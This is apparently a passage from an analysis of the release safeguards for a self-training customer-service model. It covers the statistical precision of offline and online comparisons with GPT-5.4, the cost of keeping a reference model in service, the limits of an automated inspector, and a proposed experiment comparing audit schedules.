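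The offline check has no margin for sampling error. A candidate that is no better than the deployed version would pass about half the time, and a slightly worse one would often pass too. The final version solved about six fewer simulated cases than its predecessor and had about twelve fewer confirmed faults. The team had also picked it as the best of four training variants on the same 559 cases, which favours a candidate that scored well by chance. Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences of a few faults.

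The online comparison is a better safeguard because GPT-5.4 is a fixed reference, and engineers' changes to the surrounding software affected both models. But this comparison is also imprecise. The final version's satisfaction was 1.7 points higher than GPT-5.4's (p = 0.47), which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. A comparison of this size would reliably detect only gaps of about six points or more.

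Keeping the reference model, GPT-5.4, in service costs money. Jiang and colleagues report that moving all customers to the new model lowers the cost per order by 70.5%, and moving half lowers it by 35.8%. At that rate, leaving 5% of the traffic with GPT-5.4 would give up about 3.5 percentage points of the saving, but it would collect ratings for the comparison more slowly than an even split.

An approver who sees only the scores adds no new labels, and the external model can make the same errors as the systems it inspects. Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how well its inspections agree with human annotators in each language. Collecting fresh human labels on a random sample of conversations before each release would fill this gap, and with one release every week or two, the set-up cost should be manageable.

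Jiang and colleagues did not vary the timing of their checks, and the factory studies did not involve self-training. None of this work compares audit schedules in a controlled self-training experiment, so the delays and costs above are untested calculations. Researchers could test them by running several copies of one loop from the same model, planting a known fault at a random round, and giving each copy the same label budget on a different audit schedule. The experiment would need many repetitions because both the training and the audits vary by chance.
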